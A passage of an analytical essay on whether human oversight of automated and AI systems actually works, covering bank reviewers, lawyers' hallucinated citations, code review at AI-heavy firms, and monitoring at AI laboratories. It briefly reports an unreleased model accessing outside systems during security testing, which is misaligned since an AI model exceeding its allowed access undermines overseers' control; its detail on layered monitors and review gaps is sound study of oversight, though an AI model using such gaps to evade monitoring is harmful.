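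Bank staff can also use the same freedom against a customer. The adviser had heard colleagues in the credit department refuse a business because the bank had once had a default in that industry. A researcher said some lenders turn down an application that looks good on paper if an employee has a bad feeling about it, though this is more common with property loans.

Züger and colleagues identify seven factors that shape how much influence these reviewers have and how well they use it.

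| Factor | How it can matter |
|---|---|
| Contact with the customer (advisers) | An adviser can correct mistaken entries and hear about unusual circumstances |
| Room to decide (risk analysts) | An analyst can reassess the whole case or simply follow the recommendation |
| Understanding of the system | A reviewer who knows how it works can tell when to doubt it |
| Incentives | A bonus for lending volume encourages approval, and one for accurate forecasts encourages caution |
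| Error culture | Fear of punishment makes people less willing to depart from the system |
| Experience | Experienced staff work faster, but routine can turn into bias |
| View of the profession | Staff who think the system is more objective than they are may trust it over themselves |

A further seven factors concern the technology, including data quality and whether the bank records and corrects the system's errors. Most of these factors would be familiar to a Polish job counsellor, though probably not bonuses and promotions tied to lending.

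Züger and colleagues cite a concern from earlier research that boards and front-desk advisers may pursue different values, partly because advisers lack the information to put the board's values into practice. Their own interviews revealed a more basic gap in understanding. Staff who worked with the system every day called it AI, while managers explained that it applied fixed rules without machine learning. Even some experts directly involved in lending greatly overestimated what it could do. An adviser who believes the system has learned from thousands of borrowers may hesitate to overrule it about the severance payment, whereas one who knows that it checks for a regular income can see at once why it failed.

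The study does not measure how often bank staff departed from a light or whether they were right to. Several interviewees insisted that people make the decisions. That may well be true, but banks have also had a legal reason to say so since the SCHUFA judgment.

Banks have more layers of checking than most employers. Under the "three lines of defence", business units manage their own risks, separate risk and compliance staff challenge them, and internal auditors examine both. In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture said that banks are adapting this approach to generative AI and agents. Johann Laux, who co-wrote the analysis of automation bias in the AI Act, pointed out that a firm can give an overseer two pages of instructions and mark the requirement as met, which is much cheaper than testing whether the overseer can act on them. Extra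 layers may not fix this, because all three lines could confirm that an adviser had received training without anyone knowing whether it had worked.

### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

The High Court of England and Wales had to divide blame between junior and senior professionals in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025). A barrister at the start of her career had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim she drafted for a homeless man against the council. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately invented the citations. The solicitor who instructed her had not checked them, because he did not expect a barrister to cite fictitious cases.

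In the second case, a solicitor represented a client who was suing a bank for about £89 million. The solicitor's filings contained 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The client had done the research using AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it.

The court held that lawyers must check research done with AI against authoritative sources, whether they did it themselves or relied on someone else's work. It compared this with a lawyer's responsibility for using a trainee's work. Each person who passes the work on therefore has a duty to check it.

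The consequences differed by role:

- The barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings. The court decided against them, partly because she was so junior and seemed to be working beyond her competence, and referred her to her regulator.
- The court asked the same regulator to consider whether those who supervised her and gave her work had met their own obligations.
- It referred both solicitors to the solicitors' regulator.
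- It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases judges would ask whether they had.

In *Ayinde*, the barrister's inexperience counted in her favour and against her supervisors, but she remained responsible along with them. Under the Carltona doctrine, by contrast, a civil servant's decision becomes the minister's own.

Senior lawyers can also introduce the mistake. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in Alabama a month later, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft, and neither of them checked the citations. The federal judge removed both lawyers from the case, along with the head of their practice group, whose name was on the filing. She did not punish the firm, which had rules against using AI this way and had responded promptly.

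These lawyers all had the skill and authority to catch the errors. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, and nobody needed a superior's permission to delete one. Each seems to have assumed that somebody else's work was sound. The errors were found because opponents and judges in court cases look up citations. A benefits claimant rarely has anyone to check a decision this way, and software changes usually get no such outside check.

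### Did Amazon require senior approval?

In March 2026 several news outlets reported that Amazon had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes they made with AI. Such a rule would be a clear example of a firm assigning review to more senior staff, but the evidence for it is disputed.

Amazon's shopping website had a series of failures, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, announced a new approval rule for engineers working with AI tools in an email about a meeting on the outages. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such rule existed, and its own statement also called the reports false. The statement said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code.

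Other documents suggest that the company did tighten its checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. The *Financial Times* had seen two versions of a document for the meeting, and the later one dropped a reference to AI-assisted changes. NDTV, relying on a *Business Insider* report about internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 important systems, under which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them.

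These accounts may be compatible. Amazon denies requiring senior approval for AI-assisted changes. The press reported a rule that every change to a critical system needs two reviewers, which applies whether or not AI was used and doesn't require the reviewers to be senior. Amazon's cloud business, which had its own incident in December 2025, confirmed that it had introduced a similar measure, mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which customers rely on.

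Senior approval might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool. An engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewer would have needed to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the error, and a junior engineer who worked on the system every day might have been more likely to know this than a senior engineer who did not.

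### Twice the code and the same reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides much firmer evidence about what happens to review when AI increases output. The study covers an unnamed mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

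The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. AI may not explain all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI, and with coworkers in the same month. They attributed a gain of about 46 percent to adopting and using the tools.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, partly because there were more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew by half, so reviewers could not keep up.

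| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

If the shares apply to the same months as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

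A reviewer may read good code carefully and approve it without comment, so a silent approval does not prove that the review was nominal. He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month. The AI-written changes drew slightly more comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers had too much code of every kind, but they do not seem to have approved AI code without scrutiny because it came from AI.

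The share of changes that engineers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is some evidence that hurried review did not let through many changes that immediately broke the product. Hurried review may have done little harm because the automated reviewers were good, or because human reviewers had never caught many such faults.

But engineers revert a change only if someone notices a fault and chooses to fix it by undoing the change. Suppose a fraction *d* of changes contain a serious fault, and engineers notice and revert a fraction *s* of those. They then revert a share *ds* of all changes, and a share *d*(1 − *s*) stay in the product with a serious fault. If *d* is 4 percent and *s* is one half, both shares are 2 percent. If weaker review doubles *d* to 8 percent, and *s* falls to one quarter because fewer people know the code, the revert rate is still 2 percent, but the share of changes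 that stay in the product with a serious fault triples to 6 percent.

These numbers are invented, but He and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem that reverts miss many defects and outages, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain. They also checked whether developers who submitted AI-written changes soon had to submit bug fixes. They found no sign of this, though they could not link a fix to the change that caused the bug. The evidence counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not establish that the remaining human review was good.

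Human review has also decreased in open-source projects, though with more variation. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared code review in early 2024 with code review from late 2025 to mid-2026 at 224 organizations with notable AI projects. In both periods, people reviewed about 80 percent of changes without detectable AI use. The rate for changes with AI use was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

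People reviewed a much smaller share of changes from 42 accounts that each submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter, usually through automation. For such accounts, the share fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30 percent by 2026, or to about 40 percent in projects that were active throughout the period.

Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell by more than half, whether or not a change showed signs of AI use. That measure exaggerates the decline in attention if AI uses more lines to do the same job. Still, the decline fits what happened at the software company, where human review grew more slowly than the amount of code.

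### Approving what an agent wants to do

Coding agents add a second kind of review when they ask the user for permission to run a command or edit a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93 percent of these requests.

Like a caseworker's override rate, this approval rate alone does not show how carefully people reviewed each request. But people who click "yes" 13 times out of 14 may stop reading the requests, and Anthropic cited this kind of fatigue as a reason for building a mode in which another AI model screens the agent's actions.

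Experienced users seem to move from approving an agent's steps to watching it work, which may be a more suitable form of oversight. In a study of agent use published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with long experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. An interruption at least shows that someone was paying attention, but it can come too late if the agent has already deleted something.

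### Who signs and who reads at AI laboratories

At AI laboratories, senior people approve a model's release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had an internal Safety Advisory Group review the evidence and make a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee decide, and a board committee oversee the process. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the equivalent decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's framework from that year referred to an "appropriate corporate governance body" without identifying it.

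Some of this may have changed. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own.

Like the Secretary of Agriculture in *Morgan*, these officers rely on subordinates to gather and condense the evidence. But release decisions are rare enough that the officers can study each one properly, though outsiders cannot easily tell whether they do.

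Reading what the models actually did is a different job. OpenAI monitors the AI agents that its own staff use, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response:

1. activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity
2. a model that reviews what the agent did
3. an agent that investigates
4. a further automated investigation.

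The chain makes human review feasible, but the person at the end, like the minister in *Davis*, may never see what the earlier layers did not pass on.

In an earlier version of the system, an AI monitor reviewed agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their completion, according to LLMBase, a site that summarized a March 2026 post by OpenAI. Over the monitoring period, about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity that called for human review. Staff from two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response, investigated them. If each review took ten minutes, which is only a guess, the total would be about 170 hours. A small team could manage that, so the reviewers may well have had enough time.

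The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported through formal channels, and some they had not reported. This is the reverse of what happened in Allegheny County, where call screeners caught what the software missed. The comparison does not show which interactions both the monitor and the employees missed.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people read flagged conversations, how senior they are or how long they take. The 30 minutes applied to the monitor, not the staff. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published comparable figures either. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate the minutes spent per case, though they can for Cigna or the benefits agency.

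More is known about how little of AI's ordinary work people read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic stated that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result without having to understand it.

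Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described Anthropic's engineers as managing largely by exception and moving towards running hundreds or thousands of agents at once. At OpenAI, the researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Some experienced researchers like Selsam now barely read the code and rely on models to tell them what is in it, which does not fit the idea that review falls to juniors because seniors are too busy.

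Bodkin and colleagues note that both companies publish how often people intervene in agents' work, but that no leading laboratory publishes a measure of whether staff understand that work. A person may intervene because the output failed, without having read any of it. The few remarks they quote may not be typical. But if many researchers work this way, a laboratory could have a named approver for every project and few approvers who could explain what they had approved.

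### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI halted its work several times in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz (July 2026) discussed the company's decision to withdraw an unreleased model that its staff were already using. An OpenAI employee said the model was popular and that withdrawing it for further testing slowed the company's research.

In August, eWeek reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal security testing. Mowshowitz quoted the journalist Alex Heath, who reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Training of the upcoming model Astra had stopped for two weeks, and a larger run was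 still on hold.

The pauses show that the company is able and has been willing to stop expensive work for safety reasons. They are weaker evidence about who can order one. Altman obviously could, but these accounts don't make clear whether an engineer on night duty could too, or would have to persuade someone first. If a model behaves badly in the middle of a run, whether the engineer can pause it may matter more than who signs the final assessment, because the engineer may be the only person watching.

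Someone with the technical access to stop an AI process may not have permission to do so. An engineer may be able to kill a process with one command but still expect trouble for wasting a week of computing time. A caseworker's mistaken override at a benefits agency results in one overpayment, but a mistaken halt at an AI laboratory could cost far more. This gives the company a reason to require senior approval and the engineer a reason to hesitate.

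### Where firms differ from agencies

Companies usually have weaker duties to explain their decisions than public agencies do. An agency that stops a payment must often tell the claimant why, and the claimant can appeal. Nobody outside a software company is entitled to know why it merged a change. Lending is an exception. Züger and colleagues cite a 2025 ruling of the EU Court of Justice (C-203/22) that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, so that people can understand how an automated decision used their data. Such a duty gives a court or regulator more to examine than the name and time recorded when someone approves a decision without explanation.

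Companies can also reorganize more easily than public bodies. The software company that He and colleagues studied went from mostly human to mostly automated review within months, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically. A public body might first have had to establish its legal power to do so. Moving quickly can also help oversight. Amazon could reportedly impose a second reviewer on 335 systems within weeks, although the rule was for only 90 days. Roytburg reports that Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs the previous October, mostly those of middle managers, and another 16,000 in January. Firms that remove managers have fewer people to act as authorisers, whatever their policies require.

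Commercial deadlines affect reviewers more directly than an annual budget does. At the software company, a reviewer who delayed a change also hurt the metric by which the chief technology officer had promised to measure success. Agencies have targets too, as the Polish counsellors knew, but they rarely lose customers to a competitor because a review took an extra week. AI laboratories face that risk, which makes OpenAI's pauses more notable.

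Expertise is also distributed differently in AI laboratories. The benefits agency's director can at least understand a claim when a caseworker explains it. At an AI laboratory, the engineer who reviews a change may be the only person who understands that part of the system, in which case a superior's approval would add little. Peer review makes more sense there, and a junior expert's objection is harder to dismiss.

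That advantage depends on reviewers staying expert. Bodkin and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who worked with AI were then worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The experiments concern people learning something new, so they do not show that experienced engineers forget what they know. The risk is greater for new staff, who may have to review AI-written code without having learned to write such code themselves.

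## What makes oversight valid and how to measure it

The last claim in the argument about the benefits agency is that naming an overseer does not show, on its own, that oversight exists. A judge, an engineer and a claimant who has lost a payment might each mean something different by "oversight exists". *Oversight validity* is whether an arrangement called human oversight does what its organization claims for it. It involves four questions:

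- *Law:* did someone with the legal power to decide make the decision in the way the law requires?
- *Errors:* do fewer errors remain after review than there would have been without it?
- *Responsibility:* does responsibility rest on someone who could have acted differently?
- *Evidence:* does the evidence that the organization offers support its claim?

An arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail another.

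| Case | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert caseworkers with full authority correct 720 wrong flags but overrule 864 right ones | Law: if Carltona applies, suitable officials may decide in the director's name | Errors: review adds 144 |
| The officials in *Davis* close immigration requests that they consider unexceptional | Errors: suppose they judged every request correctly | Law: only the minister could make that judgment |
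| The partner in *Johnson v. Dunn* adds citations from ChatGPT without checking them | Responsibility: the partner could easily have looked them up | Errors: the false citations reached the court |
| The benefits agency claims only that a caseworker confirmed each flag, and has a log to prove it | Evidence: the log supports this narrow claim | Responsibility: the log points to caseworkers, who cannot overrule a flag alone |

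Naming an overseer therefore provides no evidence about errors, but it can still be useful. Where a law requires an organization to appoint someone, the appointment is part of complying, and the public knows whom to ask for an explanation.

### Review that changes nothing

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term *quasi-automation* for an otherwise fully automated system that includes a person as a rubber stamp. For example, border police search air travellers picked out by an algorithm. The officers are formally allowed to ignore a recommendation, but Wagner thinks they rarely would, partly because the police also use the searches to test the algorithm. An officer can then be personally liable for a search they had little say in. Wagner relies on conversations with people who know the field rather than a count of officers' decisions, so the example illustrates the concept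 but is weak evidence of what border police do.

Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. A decision is more likely to be quasi-automated if the person:

- has little time for the task
- is poorly qualified for it
- carries heavy legal liability if something goes wrong
- gets little support, including psychological support
- has to adapt to the system, when the system should serve them
- cannot see all the relevant information
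- lacks the authority to change the decision, or hardly ever uses it.

An inspector could check most of these signs without knowing whether any particular decision was right. The inspector would need to consider liability alongside the other signs. Heavy liability for someone with little control suggests that the organization wants somebody to blame, but surgeons also carry heavy liability and have a great deal of control.

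Since Wagner's paper was published, the SCHUFA judgment has made it harder for companies in the EU to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person approve the decisions without really reviewing them.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact test, taken from the theory of computation. It treats an AI system as a program that sometimes stops for a person to answer a question. The question is a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results.

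In the benefits agency, a caseworker who confirms a flag stops the payment. If the caseworker disagrees with the flag, the team leader decides whether the payment continues, so the caseworker's answer can affect the outcome. But if the team leader refuses every proposal to continue a payment, the payment stops whatever the caseworker answers. The software and the written policy would be the same in both cases.

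Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of arrangement. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the process run or halt it. In "endpoint action", the person answers one real query at the end. In "involved interaction", the person and the machine go back and forth, possibly many times. They prefer involved interaction because it gives the person more influence and more insight into the result. It also makes it harder to trace an error to either the person or the machine, which they consider an unavoidable trade-off. Involved interaction also takes time, and an agency with three minutes per flag could not do much of it.

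A real query lets the reviewer affect the outcome, but the review can still fail. Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside circumstances. They drew the categories mainly from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, whose developers tended to blame users for any failure that wasn't technical. The categories are useful as a checklist, but they don't measure how common each type of failure is.

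The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris involved several of these categories, and a guard's wrong turn was only a small part of what went wrong. The detection system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty was working alone on his third day in the job. A guard went to check but climbed to the attic of the building next door. The employee then called his manager instead of the fire brigade, and the manager did not answer. French fire alarms do not alert the brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the brigade.

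### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had limited power to prevent the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing about a recurring filter problem. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident mainly to "human error". Elish accepts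 that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the public story focused on them and largely left out the designers, managers and regulators.

The 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, is a less clear case. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before it. Research cited by Wagner found that drivers need about ten seconds to regain even basic control from an automated system. But the safety driver had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and might have braked in time if she had been watching the road. She was held criminally liable. She had some control, but Uber had designed a job that required her constant attention even though she had nothing to do for 19 minutes.

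In both accidents, the blame fell on the people at the controls, not on those who had set their working conditions. Elish chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often this happens. By contrast, the courts that dealt with false legal citations looked at supervisors as well as the lawyers who had prepared the filings. This may be because professional rules make lawyers answer for work they put their names to.

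At the benefits agency, the caseworker named in the log or the director named in the policy could take the blame. The director could also be a crumple zone if the agency had given them no budget for more reviewers and no power to suspend the system.

People should answer for more than what they directly controlled. Under Carltona, a minister answers for decisions that officials made without the minister seeing the file. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe "agency laundering", in which someone uses a technology to obscure their responsibility and avoid accounting for a bad result, as a director does by telling the care assistant that "the system decided".

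British law has gone further in some asbestos cases. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2006 House of Lords ruling about workers who developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the court held each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. But each employer had exposed the workers to the danger, so the ruling doesn't support blaming someone who had no influence over the risk.

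The same reasoning divides responsibility sensibly at the benefits agency. The director is responsible for the choice of system, the number of caseworkers and the rule that only disagreement needs approval, even without having seen the care assistant's claim. A caseworker is responsible for ignoring wage records they had time to open. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "tracing" for a similar condition, that the system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it.

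Staff can also answer for a mistake without being punished, by explaining what happened and restoring the payment. Wagner points to EU aviation law, which promotes a "just culture" where frontline staff are punished for gross negligence but not for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience.

### Why an override rate proves little

Organizations often cite the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers do not follow, to show that their reviewers are doing something. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Two reviewers each see all 1,000 and override 30.

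| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides | 25 | 2 |
| Right recommendations that the reviewer overrides | 5 | 28 |
| Wrong recommendations that remain | 25 | 48 |
| Total errors after review | 30 | 76 |

Without review, there would have been 50 errors. Reviewer A removes 20 of them, and Reviewer B adds 26. This assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation fixes it and that overriding a right one creates an error. That is reasonable when there are only two options, such as stopping or continuing a payment, but less so when there are more, as with Poland's three profiles, where a counsellor could replace one wrong profile with another.

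Two other figures distinguish the reviewers. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overrides. Reviewer A overrides 25 of 50 (50 percent), and Reviewer B overrides 2 of 50 (4 percent). The *false-override rate* is the share of correct recommendations that a reviewer overrides. A overrides 5 of 950 (about 0.5 percent), and B overrides 28 of 950 (about 2.9 percent).

Let *e* again be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the sensitivity and *r* the false-override rate. Then

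override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*r*.

This adds useful and harmful overrides together, but the benefit of review is the difference between them. Gaube and colleagues likewise expect effective oversight to reduce both the risks that come from the AI and those that human intervention adds.

An override rate can still reveal bad oversight if the organization knows how often its system is wrong. Reviewers can correct an error only by overriding the system, so sensitivity can be no higher than the override rate divided by the system's error rate, *e*. Polish counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, according to the ministry's 2015 figures. Those changes could have corrected at most 12 percent of the errors if one profile in 20 was wrong, but could have corrected all of them if only one in 200 was wrong.

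This is a problem for Wagner's last sign, which treats rare disagreement as evidence that the reviewer has too little agency. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, handles this better by comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends also reading individual cases.

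### Planting errors

To calculate sensitivity, an organization has to know which recommendations were wrong. One way to know is to plant errors, then count how many the reviewers catch.

Small tests measure the catch rate only roughly. If the benefits agency plants 20 wrong flags and its caseworkers catch 14, the catch rate is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent. The caseworkers could be missing anywhere from one in eight such errors to more than half. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would require roughly 320 planted flags. With 20 flags, each of the five caseworkers would get only four, far too few to judge anyone individually.

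The result also depends on which errors the organization plants. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with an AI coding agent, whose code sometimes contained a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39 percent), but the rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. An organization could therefore raise its score substantially by planting easier errors.

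Asking reviewers how well they did cannot replace checking whether they caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 attempts where programmers missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Reviewers may also behave differently when they suspect a test. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results halfway through, the share of hidden defects the programmers fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice may explain some of the increase. The improvement may also be short-lived. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when there was one faultless task in between. These samples are small, but a reviewer who has just learned of a mistake may be unusually alert.

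Airports have used planted errors for years. Their software adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real baggage and records whether screeners notice. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, and the added images make targets more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack. The test may therefore improve detection as well as measure it. That is welcome if the planting continues, but a score from one week of testing could overstate how well screeners do in a week without planted images.

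AI laboratories have not published such a test of their human reviewers, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research. The report proposes planting flaws throughout the work of a laboratory's AI agents and measuring how many get past both the automated monitors and the people. Anthropic's monitors, for example, flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. Planting flaws only in those 50 would test the readers but not the filters that decide what reaches them. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

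A planted flag on a real claim could stop someone's payment, so the benefits agency would need to use invented claimants or old cases whose correct outcome is now known. A diligent caseworker who phones an invented employer will discover the test. The agency should also include flags it knows are right, because a caseworker who rejected every flag would catch all 20 planted errors.

### Checking real decisions

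In a blind second review, another person decides a random sample of real cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. This avoids artificial errors and any risk of copying the system. But the second reviewer also makes mistakes, and when system errors are rare, those mistakes can outnumber the system errors they find. Suppose the second reviewer is right 90 percent of the time and decides the 1,000 cases. They would disagree with 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations, but also with 95 of the 950 right ones. About two thirds of the disagreements would be the second reviewer's own errors, so someone would have to examine each one.

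Random samples also contain few errors. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, a sample of 400 will include about 20 wrong ones, so the estimate of sensitivity will be about as imprecise as one based on 20 planted errors. At the benefits agency, a second reviewer who sees only flagged claims already knows what the system recommended, so the agency would have to mix in claims that the system had not flagged.

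In a cheaper version, the first reviewer records a judgment before seeing the system's recommendation, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests. The agency could then see how often the system changes a caseworker's mind, and in which direction. Recording a judgment first takes extra time on every case, and a caseworker in a hurry may enter a guess.

Time logs are much easier to collect. They can show that a review was too short to be real, as 1.2 seconds would be for a medical file, but a long review time is weaker evidence that the review was good. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the difference may be time spent on the repair. A caseworker who knows about the log can also leave a file open without reading it.

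Counting clicks or keystrokes would be a worse measure. Programmers spent about 62 percent of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43 percent when they missed it. An activity monitor would record those pauses as idleness, but the programmers may have been reading or thinking.

Logs can also measure how long a problem continues after someone could have noticed it. Pistillo and colleagues divide this into the time until a monitor raises a flag, the time from the flag until a person looks at it, and the time from then until someone fixes the problem. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A log that ended when the review began would have made the response look almost immediate.

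The agency could also keep records of authority, showing for each decision who was able to change the result, who proposed a change, who refused it and why. These records would help a court decide whether the right person acted, and would reveal a team leader who turns down every proposal. But managers can discourage changes that staff are formally permitted to make, as they did in the Polish offices. A caseworker who expects a refusal will not propose anything, so the records will show no refusals.

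Because the record names the caseworker, it can also lead people to blame them. Adding who set the quota and who chose the threshold for flagging a claim would let an inquiry trace responsibility to more senior people.

### What claimants believe about the human

An organization has a reason to claim human oversight even if it has measured nothing, because people seem to trust a process more when a person takes part. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied this using a system Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rented out property, then ran an online experiment with 223 participants. Some participants read that an AI system would decide whether to send the owner a warning, while others read that a civil servant would decide after evaluating the AI's output.

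Participants considered the civil servant and AI together more able and more benevolent than the AI alone. An exploratory analysis found that they also saw more integrity in the combination. Those who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker tended to consider the process fairer. The municipality's average benevolence rating was still negative with the civil servant, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 without.

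A person's role in the decision may affect perceived fairness more than their presence does. Earlier studies in which a human only supervised the AI found no clear gain in perceived fairness. Yurrita and colleagues suggest their result differed partly because the civil servant in their study made the final decision. In the interviews, people valued someone who could understand their circumstances and give them a chance to argue their case. The study did not vary the civil servant's rank, so it does not show whether the public would trust a director more than a caseworker.

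The study also measured people's opinions of a described process, not whether the decisions were right. Participants could not tell a civil servant who would study the evidence from one who would click "confirm" after three seconds. The benefits agency could gain the same trust by telling the care assistant that a person had reviewed her claim, even if that person had never opened her wage records.

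## Ways to match the duty to the person who does it

Suppose the benefits agency plants wrong flags and finds that its caseworkers miss most of them. It could let the caseworkers decide alone, send more cases to senior staff, or redesign the reviewing job. It could also hold the director to standards for staffing and time, or stop treating individual reviewers as the main safeguard. Most of these remedies take staff time, and the agency has only five caseworkers and one team leader.

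### Letting reviewers decide alone

The agency could stop requiring the team leader's approval and ask caseworkers to record a reason whichever way they decide. In the earlier model of a caseworker's choice, objecting would then be worthwhile whenever a flag was more likely wrong than right.

Making agreement as much work as disagreement takes a lot of time, though. If a reason takes one minute to write, writing one for each of 12,000 flags would take 200 of the caseworkers' 600 hours. Picking a reason from a menu in ten seconds would reduce that to about 33 hours, but a caseworker can pick one without reading the file.

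Reviewers with more freedom may also use it badly. Green reviewed research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people usually override algorithms in harmful ways. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A judge may know something missing from the score, so not every override is a mistake, but the racial gap is hard to defend and is the kind of favouritism that critics of unchecked discretion fear.

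Call screeners in Allegheny County often recognized families whose risk a faulty tool had underestimated. The agency could therefore give caseworkers the final say and check a sample of their decisions, including those that agreed with the system. Green also suggests tracking racial disparities in overrides.

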